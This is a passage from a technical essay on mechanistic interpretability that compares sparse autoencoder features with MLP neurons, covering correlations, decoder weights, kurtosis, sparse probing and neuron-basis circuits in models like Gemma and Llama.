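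SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B detected known concepts best with about 200 active features per token. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The Sonnet SAEs averaged fewer than 300, but Sonnet is probably a much larger model, and nobody has published the best number for it.

SAEs can also miss features that are uncorrelated with each other. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in artificial data generated from independent features, but recovered only 7–9% of those features.

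Neither study of blending compared SAE features with neurons, so we have to infer how blending affects a best match. Suppose A and B are both rare, and B occurs on a fifth of A's tokens and nowhere else. The table compares an SAE feature for A alone with one that includes a quarter of B.

| What the neuron responds to | Correlation with a pure feature for A | Correlation with the blended feature |
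|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| A and B, added together | 0.95 | 0.97 |

At this strength, blending in some of B slightly lowers the feature's correlation with a neuron dedicated to A and slightly raises its correlation with neurons that respond to B. Subtracting some of B would usually matter even less, because on most of B's tokens it only pushes an inactive feature further below its threshold. Much heavier blending would substantially lower the correlation with a dedicated neuron, as sharing a neuron among many features does.

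Blending more underlying features into one SAE feature would raise its best match only if some neuron mixed the same ones, which may be uncommon. Superposition works best when a neuron combines things that rarely occur together, such as the languages of neuron 489, whereas the SAE blends things that often do. SAE errors therefore probably lower more best matches than they raise, though nobody has measured this. Retraining the SAE with more features, or with more of them active at once, and repeating the search would show how much a given match depends on blending. Feature splitting can also lower correlations in a larger SAE, so it would help to vary the number of active features separately.

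### A few extreme tokens

Pearson correlation gives a lot of weight to large values, so a few tokens can determine it. Suppose a feature and a neuron are unrelated except on the first token of each text, where both are $h$ standard deviations above their usual averages. If first tokens are a share $p$ of all tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{h^2p(1-p)}{h^2p(1-p)+1}$$

With $h = 20$ and texts of 1,000 tokens, this gives a correlation of 0.29. The same two units would have a correlation of 0.44 with 500-token texts and 0.76 with 128-token texts.

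Language models commonly produce extreme values at the first token. Elhage and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few coordinates of the residual stream, called outlier dimensions, reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models by placing each token in the vocabulary first in a text. More than 98% of the tokens produced extreme values there. They rarely did so later in a text, though full stops and line breaks sometimes do.

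Attention blocks have no earlier tokens to draw on at the first token, so they apply the same linear map to its vector in every text. This moves the vector towards a direction that one or two early MLP blocks greatly amplify. In Qwen3 8B, the seventh of 36 layers writes the extreme values, and the last two layers cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies the MLP block as the main source of such values. It reports that the first token's activations become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

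More evidence suggests that Adam is why these values sit in a few fixed coordinates. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, reports that models trained with plain gradient descent have no privileged basis in the residual stream.

An SAE in the middle of such a model receives the extreme values in full, whereas neurons receive them after a normalisation step that scales each vector to a standard length. Sun's team found that the normalised vectors of extreme tokens are nearly identical across texts, because a few huge coordinates dominate them. A neuron that responds strongly to this vector will do so at the start of every text. It will therefore correlate with any feature that is active there, even if the two respond to different things elsewhere.

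In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten models in which extreme activations put 70–99.9% of the middle layers' variance in a single direction. Each SAE used 38 to 106 features, about 1% of its live features, to reconstruct that direction. In Llama 3.1, these features were active almost only on the first token. A neuron in an early layer that helps write the extreme values could have a correlation near 1 with one of these features.

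If Sonnet's SAE had only about a hundred such features among its million, they would barely change the 18% share of features whose best-matching neuron has a correlation above 0.3. But the count depends on how the SAE is trained. Delisle and Tan used SAEs that allowed a fixed number of active features. When they added an activity penalty, which the Sonnet SAEs also had, the number of features partly aligned with the dominant direction in GPT-2 rose from 65 to 1,307. It is unclear how many of these were active mainly on extreme tokens.

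Extreme tokens can also hide a match. Most features are inactive on the first token, so if a neuron's activation is very high there, these features can't account for the variance this adds. Suppose a neuron and a feature have a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary tokens. If the neuron is also 100 standard deviations above its usual mean on the first token of each 1,000-token text, the correlation over all tokens falls to about 0.27.

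The obvious test is to drop these tokens and recompute the correlation. Dropping only the first position may not be enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing so reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* dropped the first eight positions of each document when plotting activations, because those positions produced extreme values. A safer rule is to drop every token whose residual stream vector is unusually long, wherever it occurs. The description of the Sonnet search doesn't mention removing any tokens.

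### Combining the tests

No single test separates all the causes, but they predict different combinations of results.

| Cause of the correlation | Switch the neuron off | Drop extreme tokens | Compare within one kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neuron | Feature nearly disappears | Correlation remains | Correlation remains |
| One of many contributors | Feature falls a little | Correlation remains | Correlation falls if the topic makes the contributors active together |
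| Shared cause | Feature doesn't change | Correlation remains | Correlation disappears if the topic is the cause |
| Extreme tokens | Feature doesn't change on ordinary tokens | Correlation disappears | Correlation remains, since every text has a first token |

The table assumes that each correlation has only one explanation. A neuron might both write a little to a feature and share a cause with it, and ablation would then show a real but small effect. Researchers can compare the size of that effect with the neuron's own term in the formula for $r_k$ to see how much of the correlation the neuron's writing explains.

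Ablation also needs a comparison with other neurons and other features. Switching off a neuron that helps write the extreme values could disturb much of the model, so a fall in one feature would not show that the neuron has a special link to it. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing individual weights of this kind severely damaged a model's predictions.

Removing an SAE feature is a different experiment, and its results can be misleading. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal worsened predictions the most had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start. Delisle and Tan traced most of this effect to parts of these features that normally cancel each other out. Removing one feature leaves the others' parts uncancelled, so predictions get worse even if the removed feature corresponds to nothing in the model.

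## What weights and groups of neurons reveal that one correlation does not

A best-match correlation compares a feature with one neuron at a time and depends heavily on how rare the feature is. The SAE's weights instead show how the feature combines all the neurons, however rarely it is active. Researchers can also test how well a small group of neurons predicts the feature.

### Decoder weights in the neuron basis

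In an SAE trained on neuron activations, each feature's decoder direction has one weight per neuron. When the feature is active, a positive weight raises the SAE's estimate of that neuron's activation and a negative weight lowers it. In the one-layer study, every direction has length 1, so its squared weights add up to 1 and each squared weight is one neuron's share of the direction. A feature that copied a neuron would have a weight near 1 for that neuron and near 0 for the other 511.

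For the Arabic feature, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues found 27 neurons with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. A ReLU neuron's activation can't go below zero, so a negative weight can only cancel activity that the decoder's constant term or other features have added. A search for the highest correlation would miss neurons with negative weights. Even a neuron active on half of all tokens but never on Arabic script would have a correlation of only −0.04 with a perfect Arabic feature.

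A random direction over 512 neurons would have about 12 weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, since a typical weight is $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. The Arabic feature has 27, roughly twice as many, so it is spread out but seems more concentrated on some neurons than a random direction would be.

### How many features follow one neuron

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) examined the weights of a whole SAE. The model had one layer, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 neurons with the GELU nonlinearity, a smooth version of ReLU. The SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on 2 billion tokens. When Nanda replaced the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 92% of the benefit it gets from its MLP block. Replacing them with their averages kept only 25%.

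About 60% of the features were active on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. Nanda excluded these because they seemed uninterpretable and removing them barely affected the reconstruction. For each of the roughly 6,500 remaining features, Nanda computed the share of the squared decoder weight in the top neuron and in the next nine.

| Type of feature | Cut-off | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron dominates | Over 35% in the top neuron and under 10% in the next nine | 3.9% |
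| A few neurons dominate | All remaining features | 4.0% |
| Spread out | Under 35% in the top ten together | 92.1% |

Nanda had expected many more features to depend on one or a few neurons. Only some neurons are active on any given token, so features that copy single neurons or small clusters should be useful for rebuilding the activations. One feature that did follow a single neuron was active in titles and headlines and made capitalised tokens more likely.

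The cut-offs are loose at both ends. A feature can count as "dominated" by one neuron when that neuron has only 35% of the squared weight, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.59 between the decoder direction and the neuron's axis. A feature with 30% of its squared weight on its top ten neurons counts as spread out, although this is six times the share of about 5% that the top ten would have in a random direction over 2,048 neurons.

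Nanda also couldn't rule out that the SAE had learned noisy versions of much sparser features. A little noise can make a sparse feature look spread out. Suppose a feature's true direction is a single neuron with weight 1, and training leaves random weights with a typical size of 1/30 on the other 2,047 neurons. Those small weights make up 69% of the total squared weight. The top neuron has only 31% and the top ten have 34%, so the feature counts as spread out.

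Another caveat is that a bug in the training code let the lengths of the decoder directions drift away from 1. The shares don't depend on length, but Nanda warned that the bug may have affected other results. Some of the weight may also be irrelevant to the model. The block's output matrix compresses 2,048 neuron activations into 512 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on what the model does next. The SAE still has to reconstruct the activity in those dimensions, so Nanda suggested training it on the block's output instead.

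*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives more reason to suspect that some of the spread across neurons comes from training. In transcoders that allowed a fixed number of active features, features without a matching neuron stayed close to their random starting weights. The median cosine similarity between their encoder directions before and after training was 0.48, compared with near zero for features with a matching neuron. The researchers then started each encoder direction at a neuron's input direction. Training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Equally good reconstructions can therefore have mostly spread-out or mostly neuron-aligned weights. But the random starting weights don't explain every spread-out feature, since in a transcoder of another design, most active features moved well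 away from their starting weights, including those without a matching neuron.

Nanda's 3.9% also counts every feature equally, however often it is active. In a transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9% of features had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.6 to the same neuron, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations. In early layers, such features' share of activations was near zero. A one-layer model has to do its early processing in its only MLP block, which may be one reason Nanda found so few of them.

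### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it needs no cut-off for what counts as a large weight. For $n$ weights $w_j$ that average about zero, it is

$$K = \frac{n \sum_j w_j^4}{\left(\sum_j w_j^2\right)^2}$$

Raising the weights to the fourth power makes the largest ones count most. $K$ equals the number of neurons if one neuron has all the weight, and 3 if the weights follow a bell curve. Researchers often subtract 3 from $K$ and report the result as the excess kurtosis.

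Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis to test for a privileged basis in the residual stream. The coordinates of a random direction are distributed almost like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If a model represents its features in random directions, the coordinates of its activation vectors should also have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation of the activations brought it back to almost exactly 3. In the 12-million-parameter models studied in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

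Nanda measured the kurtosis of each feature's decoder weights. Almost all features had higher kurtosis than random directions, with values up to 1,700. By the formula, a kurtosis of 1,700 means one neuron has about 91% of the squared weight.

This result is compatible with the finding that 92.1% of features are spread out. Suppose ten neurons each have 3% of a feature's squared weight, and the weights on the other 2,038 neurons follow a bell curve and make up the remaining 70%. The feature counts as spread out, but its excess kurtosis is about 17. The neuron basis is privileged because features put more weight on some neurons than a random direction would, even if those neurons have less than half of the squared weight. The single neuron hidden by noise in the earlier example also shows up in the kurtosis, where the excess is about 190.

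Differences in scale between neurons could also produce a high kurtosis. Suppose every feature is a random mixture of neurons, but 5% of the neurons have activations five times as large as the others. Their decoder weights will also be about five times as large, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 17 even though no feature has a special relation to any neuron. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its neuron's activation before computing the kurtosis would remove this effect.

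### Encoder directions and the 2026 weight-based account

Nanda used decoder weights because the decoder direction is probably closer to how the model represents a feature. The median cosine similarity between encoder and decoder directions is 0.5, which is far above chance, but at that value only a quarter of the encoder direction's squared length lies along the decoder direction. So even when a feature's decoder direction is mostly one neuron, the encoder may use many other neurons to detect the feature.

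The rare features that Nanda left out are an extreme case. Of these nearly 10,000 features, 97.5% had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, but their decoder directions had little in common. If we compared only their encoder weights, they would look like copies of one feature. A second SAE with a different random start had the same shared encoder direction, but Nanda couldn't work out what it represented.

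In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the encoder–decoder similarity in larger models, using SAEs trained on the residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B it averaged about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama 3.1 8B it was well below the Gemma values throughout.

Their main aim was to use weights alone to work out what features do, without running the model on text. They compared each encoder direction with the tokens' starting vectors to see which tokens activate the feature. They compared each decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens, and with the next layer's attention weights. They didn't compare features with MLP neurons, so the study doesn't show how many features match a neuron.

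A feature can have a low best match because it comes from a token's starting vector and not from neurons. In the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many encoder directions matched the starting vectors of a group of closely related tokens. Such features became very rare after the first third of the model, so in a model like Llama they would explain few low matches at the midpoint, where the Sonnet SAEs are.

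Liu and Deng also checked whether weights predict a feature's effects. They removed features whose decoder directions pointed to a coherent group of next tokens, and measured how much the model's score for the top token in that group changed. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for other features of similar decoder length that were active on the same token. Researchers could extend this approach to neurons in layers after the SAE, which the Sonnet search left out, by comparing a feature's decoder direction with those neurons' input weights.

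### When weights and correlation disagree

Two invented features show how much the two measurements can differ. Suppose the first is active on 1 token in 1,000 and raises the activations of 100 neurons by 1 each. One of these neurons responds to nothing else. The other 99 also fluctuate for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. The second feature raises one neuron by 3 and sixteen others by 0.25 each. Its main neuron responds equally strongly to ten other features that are just as common, and each of the sixteen responds equally strongly to 49 others.

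| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squared decoder weight in the top neuron | 1% | 90% |
| Best-match correlation | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with each of the other neurons | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The SAE can still detect the second feature, because no other feature activates all sixteen of the smaller neurons together.

A researcher could have found the first feature by studying a single neuron, but that neuron accounts for only a hundredth of what the feature represents. The second feature's activity is mostly in one neuron, yet that neuron is a poor guide to when the feature is active. So whether a feature "is" a neuron can depend on whether we are asking about detection, for which correlation is better suited, or representation, for which decoder weights are better suited.

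### Predicting a feature from a group of neurons

A feature that matches no single neuron well may still be easy to detect from a few neurons together. To test this, researchers choose the best 1, 5, 20 or 100 neurons, fit a weighted sum of their activations to predict whether the feature is active, and measure the accuracy on new text for each group size. If accuracy hardly improves after the first neuron, that neuron is enough. If it levels off at 20, a small group carries the information, and if it is still rising at 100, the information is widely spread.

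The table shows an invented example. The feature is active on 3 tokens in 10,000 and raises each neuron's activation by 2 standard deviations of that neuron's other activity. This other activity follows a bell curve and is independent between neurons. Adding $k$ such neurons multiplies the rise by $k$ but the standard deviation of the other activity by only $\sqrt{k}$. The last column is the F1 score at the best threshold. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 only if both are perfect.

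| Neurons in the group | Rise of the sum, in standard deviations | Correlation with the feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 0.15 | over 0.99 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

No single neuron detects the feature well here, but 20 together detect it almost perfectly. Their correlation with it is still only 0.15, so the plot should show precision and recall as well as correlation. Adding more neurons would help less if their other activity were correlated.

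### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues ran tests of this kind on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted more than 100 human-defined properties, such as "this text is French", rather than SAE features. They used sparse probing, which trains a classifier on at most $k$ neurons from one layer. They lowered $k$ from 256 to 1, at each step keeping the neurons with the largest weights and retraining the classifier.

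The researchers' clearest example of a group is three neurons in one layer that are active on the phrase "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, some of which activate it more strongly than "social security" does. But these phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

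Other properties seemed to be represented by a single neuron. One neuron, for example, was active almost only on French text. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. By contrast, classifiers that predicted whether a factual statement was false became more accurate as they used more neurons, reaching 90% accuracy at about 1,024. The researchers suspected that these classifiers had picked up a general response to unexpected text instead of a representation of falsehood.

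For two-word phrases, they repeated the test with random mixtures of neurons, much like the rotation baseline. Individual neurons predicted the phrases better than the mixtures did. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, and many others were nearly as good. As they added neurons, the error fell steadily up to a certain group size and then stopped falling. They suggest that this size may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase.

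A group that predicts better than any of its members doesn't prove superposition, though. "Athlete" might be the union of separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, and "living female footballer" might combine a neuron for each of the three properties. Checking which neurons are active together can identify a union, since only one of the union's neurons should be active for each athlete, but it can't distinguish a true combination of properties from superposition.

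The choice of examples can also make a group of neurons look better at detecting a phrase than it is. In the phrase experiments, 20% of the examples contained the target phrase, and the rest contained just one of its words. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of a phrase's occurrences and wrongly flags 1% of other tokens. Its precision would be 96% on a sample with 20% positives, but under 3% if the phrase made up 3 in 10,000 tokens.

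*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similar problem in newer models. On a standard set of 113 classification tasks, neurons did as well as or better than transcoder features in all eight comparisons. Transcoder features were better mainly at detecting two-word phrases, so the researchers tested 1,500 more such phrases. Neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit contained the target phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The high AUC had made it look as if single neurons represented these phrases.

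The same study has an example of learned features that depend on a small group of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, and none is specific to the colour. The transcoder mixes two to four neurons to form features that respond only to "red".

### Why predicting from all the neurons is not a test

If the SAE takes neuron activations as input, as in the one-layer studies, a classifier given all the neurons can always predict a feature, because it can learn the feature's encoder weights. It could do this even for an SAE with random weights, so its success would provide no evidence about the model.

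If a feature really depends on a small group of neurons, accuracy should rise much faster with group size than it does for a random direction. Suppose there are 2,048 neurons whose activity is independent and equally variable. For a random encoder direction, the best single neuron would have a correlation of about 0.08 with the weighted sum before the ReLU. The best 5 neurons would reach 0.16, the best 20 0.29 and the best 100 0.52.

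In Sonnet, the SAE reads the residual stream, so a classifier that uses all the neurons isn't guaranteed to predict the feature. If it did, that would still be only weak evidence that neurons produce the feature. Each layer's neurons all read from the stream and outnumber its dimensions, so together they probably carry most of its information, including information that didn't come from neurons. The classifier could also fit the feature by accident, because there are millions of neurons to choose from and the feature is active on few tokens. To check for this, researchers would need to choose the neurons on one set of documents and measure accuracy on another.

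## Whether features are just neurons in another basis

A feature that isn't a copy of any neuron could still be related to the neurons in another way. One common suggestion is that features are just neurons in another basis, but people can mean any of four things by this:

- Each feature is a neuron.
- Features are a rotation of the neurons, so there are as many features as neurons, they lie at right angles to each other, and each is a fixed mixture of neurons.
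- Features are an overcomplete set of directions, meaning that there are more of them than dimensions.
- Neurons serve as well as features for explaining what the model does, whether or not the two match.

### Copies and rotations

The Arabic script feature in the one-layer model shows that not every feature is a neuron. The share of features that are neurons depends on the model, the layer and the method. In another one-layer model, Nanda's decoder weights give a share of about 4%. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the decoder directions of 16,384 transcoder features with the output vectors of 9,216 neurons in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only 3.2% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66% had no similarity above 0.3 with any neuron.

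The share can be much higher late in large models. Using a looser cut-off of 0.6 for both encoder and decoder, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that 37.1% of the features in a transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B matched a neuron. These features accounted for 82.8% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 1B, only 5.9% of features matched. The gap arises partly because the larger model has three times as many neurons per block, while both transcoders had about 262,000 features.

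Features can't be a rotation of the neurons if there are more features than neurons. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and the main SAE in the one-layer study has 4,096 features. Many of these features are far from perpendicular to each other. For example, the three base64 features have similar decoder directions.

### Three directions in a plane

A basis is a set of directions whose weighted sums give every vector in the space in exactly one way. In a plane, any two directions form a basis unless they lie along the same line. With a third direction, there is more than one way to build each vector. Bricken and colleagues use the word more loosely when they call features an "overcomplete linear basis".

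Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons and the model represents three underlying features. Feature A activates only neuron 1, B activates only neuron 2, and C activates both equally. Their unit-length directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If both neurons have an activation of 1, the cause could be A and B, each with strength 1, or C alone with strength 1.41. A change of basis can't distinguish these two cases, because it only turns the two activations into two other numbers.

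An SAE chooses C, because its activity penalty is 1.41 for C alone and 2 for A and B together. It can compute all three features from the neuron activations $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \quad f_B = \text{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \quad f_C = \text{ReLU}\big(1.41\,(n_1 + n_2 - 1)\big)$$

| Neuron activations | $f_A$ | $f_B$ | $f_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
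| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

This would be impossible without the ReLU. C's direction is a multiple of the sum of A's and B's, so any weighted sum of the neurons that is zero for A and for B is also zero for C. Features can therefore be functions of the neurons without being a rotation of them. The SAE wrongly activates C when A and B occur together, so the scheme works only if they rarely do.

A has exactly the same direction as neuron 1, but C activates neuron 1 too. If the three features are rare, equally frequent and never active together, A and C each have a correlation of only 0.71 with neuron 1.

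### Whether the model has more features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* explains why a model might use an overcomplete set of directions. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophy paper, accepts this explanation and concludes that features are more plausibly patterns across many neurons than single neurons. But researchers build SAEs to be overcomplete, so an SAE's size is not evidence about the model. The relevant evidence is how many of the SAE's features correspond to something the model represents.

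In the one-layer study, 3,636 of the 4,096 features remain after removing the dead and ultra-rare ones, about seven times the number of neurons. The typical feature in a random sample was interpretable. Both findings support the overcomplete view, although feature splitting means that several SAE features may correspond to one underlying feature.

Another test is whether the same features appear when training starts from different random weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* ran this test on one block of Gemma 3 4B, counting a feature as repeatable if a second transcoder had one with similar encoder and decoder directions. Making the transcoder 32 times as large, from 32,000 features to a million, only slightly more than doubled the number of repeatable features, from about 9,800 to about 22,000.

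The researchers point out that 22,000 is close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the block if positive and negative activations count separately. But only 10,500 of the repeatable features matched a neuron, so the others aren't just copies of neurons. The neurons are overcomplete in the residual stream, since the block has 10,240 neurons and the stream has 2,560 dimensions.

So the repeatable features outnumber the dimensions, but there is little sign of hundreds of thousands of distinct features in this block. Some features that didn't repeat may still reflect something real. For example, two transcoders could divide the same continuous underlying feature at different places.

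### The argument from correlation

The low correlations in Sonnet might seem to show that researchers should study features instead of neurons. Written out, the argument is:

1. If features were neurons, each would have a closely matching neuron.
2. Most features have no closely matching neuron.
3. So most features are not neurons.
4. So neurons are the wrong unit for understanding the model.

Step 1 is true of exact copies, which would have a correlation of 1. It is less reliable for near-copies, because a feature that covers only part of a neuron's activity can have a correlation of 0.3 or less with it.

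The evidence for step 2 is that 82% of the sampled features had a best-match correlation of 0.3 or lower. This rules out exact copies among the neurons searched, so step 3 follows if "are neurons" means "are copies of neurons", but not if a small part of a neuron's activity also counts. Low correlations also don't rule out that the features are a rotation of the neurons. If features were a random rotation of 512 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the average best-match correlation would be only about 0.13.

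Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose each neuron responded to one part of speech and each feature to one topic. The correlations between neurons and features would be low, but both would be easy to understand. Templeton and colleagues noted that neurons could be interpretable even if no feature matched them, and tested the neurons' interpretability separately.

The argument also assumes that SAE features are a good guide to the model's underlying features. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 with the highest activations can be active on any token. Most of these neurons were interpretable, so neurons seem to be the right units in this model.

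The researchers then trained an SAE on one block's output, with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For each neuron, they found the decoder direction closest to its output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, where perfect recovery would give 1 and random directions would give about 0.23. A transcoder reached 0.709. An SAE can therefore miss the neurons even when they are the right units, at least in a small model like this one.

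### Comparing how interpretable the units are

Step 4 needs evidence about how well researchers can understand each kind of unit. In the one-layer study's blind scoring of 162 features and neurons, the median feature scored 12 out of 14 and the median neuron scored 0. Bricken's team sampled text from 11 levels of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the text that activates them most.

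The team also had Claude write an explanation of each unit from examples of its activity. Claude then used the explanation to judge whether the unit makes particular output tokens more likely. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude's explanations also predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons.

For Sonnet, Templeton's team used Claude 3 Opus to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. It did significantly better on the features. In another test, the same model rated how well the text that activates a unit fits the unit's description, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Features again scored higher than neurons. These results are better evidence for step 4 than the correlations, and that evidence would be just as strong if every feature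 had a correlation of 0.6 with some neuron.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automated explanations to SAEs at several layers of several models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the 2024 paper also found features more interpretable than neurons.

Ye and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They ran SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, on SAE features and neurons. One of its tests scores how accurately a language model can use a written explanation of a unit to predict where that unit is active. As a control, they scored the neurons of models with random weights. One of the researchers also looked at 50 random units of each kind, without knowing which were which, and counted those with a clear pattern.

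| Study | Model | Measure | Features | Neurons | Guessing or random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | Median human score out of 14 | 12 | 0 | – |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | Accuracy on output tokens | 74% | 58% | 50% |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Automated score | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Automated score | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
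| Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Units with a clear pattern, out of 50 | 15 | 14 | – |

The automated scores of neurons and SAE features look less equal when compared with the control, a model with random weights. In Gemma 2 2B, the trained model's neurons score only 0.03 higher than the control's neurons, while SAE features score 0.10 higher. Neurons with random weights may score this well because many of them respond to particular tokens. When Bricken's team trained an SAE on a version of their model with shuffled weights, many of the SAE's features responded to a single token.

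The human check in Gemma 2 2B has a different problem, which is that the researcher saw only the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly. Bricken's team had tried to avoid this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in Gemma 3 4B, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged on their strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

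This also helps explain another result of Ye and colleagues. When they kept only the ten most active neurons on each token, the neurons' automated score rose to 0.77 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 in Llama 3.1 8B, almost level with SAE features. But those ten neurons explained 16% and 24% of the variance in the block's output, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs. So neurons become about as easy to interpret as features if one ignores their weaker activations, but most of the block's output is then left unexplained.

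### Whether the unexplained part matters

The variance that a few neurons leave unexplained may not matter much for the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* replaced MLP blocks with sparse approximations and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The most active neurons alone did worse than transcoders. After a trained linear correction was added to the neurons' combined output, they gave predictions closer to the original model's than the transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the blocks' outputs better.

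That comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, whereas a transcoder normally learns only to reproduce a block's output. A test using Jacobians avoids this problem. A block's Jacobian is a matrix describing how its output responds to small changes in its input. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real block's. Using only the features that match neurons gave about the same similarity, while using only the other features gave about 0.05.

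So the features with no matching neuron help to reconstruct the block's output but explain little of how the block responds to small changes. The researchers didn't test larger changes. They also studied transcoders for single blocks, whereas an SAE feature in Sonnet might combine neurons from many layers.

### A circuit made of neurons

The strongest case for neurons comes from work on circuits, which are small sets of units that account for how a model does a particular task. Researchers had generally built circuits from SAE features because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be small, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

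Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. It uses pairs of phrases such as "The parents", which "are" should follow, and "The parent", which "is" should follow. They measured the difference $m$ between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. Using 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, they estimated how much each unit affects $m$ and kept the units with the largest effects as the circuit. They then set every other unit to its average over the dataset and measured $m$ again on 40 new pairs:

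$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{all}}$ is the result for the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ is the result with every unit set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. The researchers also ran the opposite test, which they call completeness, by setting only the circuit's units to their averages. The ideal result is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

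Earlier comparisons mistakenly treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the down-projection ($W_{\text{out}}$), as neurons, although those coordinates aren't a privileged basis. Measuring before the down-projection, where each coordinate is a neuron, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that each neuron's output vector is spread over all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so preserving that neuron's effect can take many coordinates.

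The remaining gap with SAE features came from the method used to estimate each unit's effect. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient of $m$ over several steps; the researchers used ten. They switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers and needs only one step. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAE features. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the researchers reported only integrated gradients. Neurons in those models again gave much smaller circuits than the blocks' outputs and came close to SAE features.

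They then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the same model. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The method found 257 neurons with large effects. To interpret them, the researchers used descriptions from Transluce, an AI research organisation. Transluce had used a language model to write 20 candidate descriptions of each neuron, then kept the one that let another model best predict the neuron's activations.

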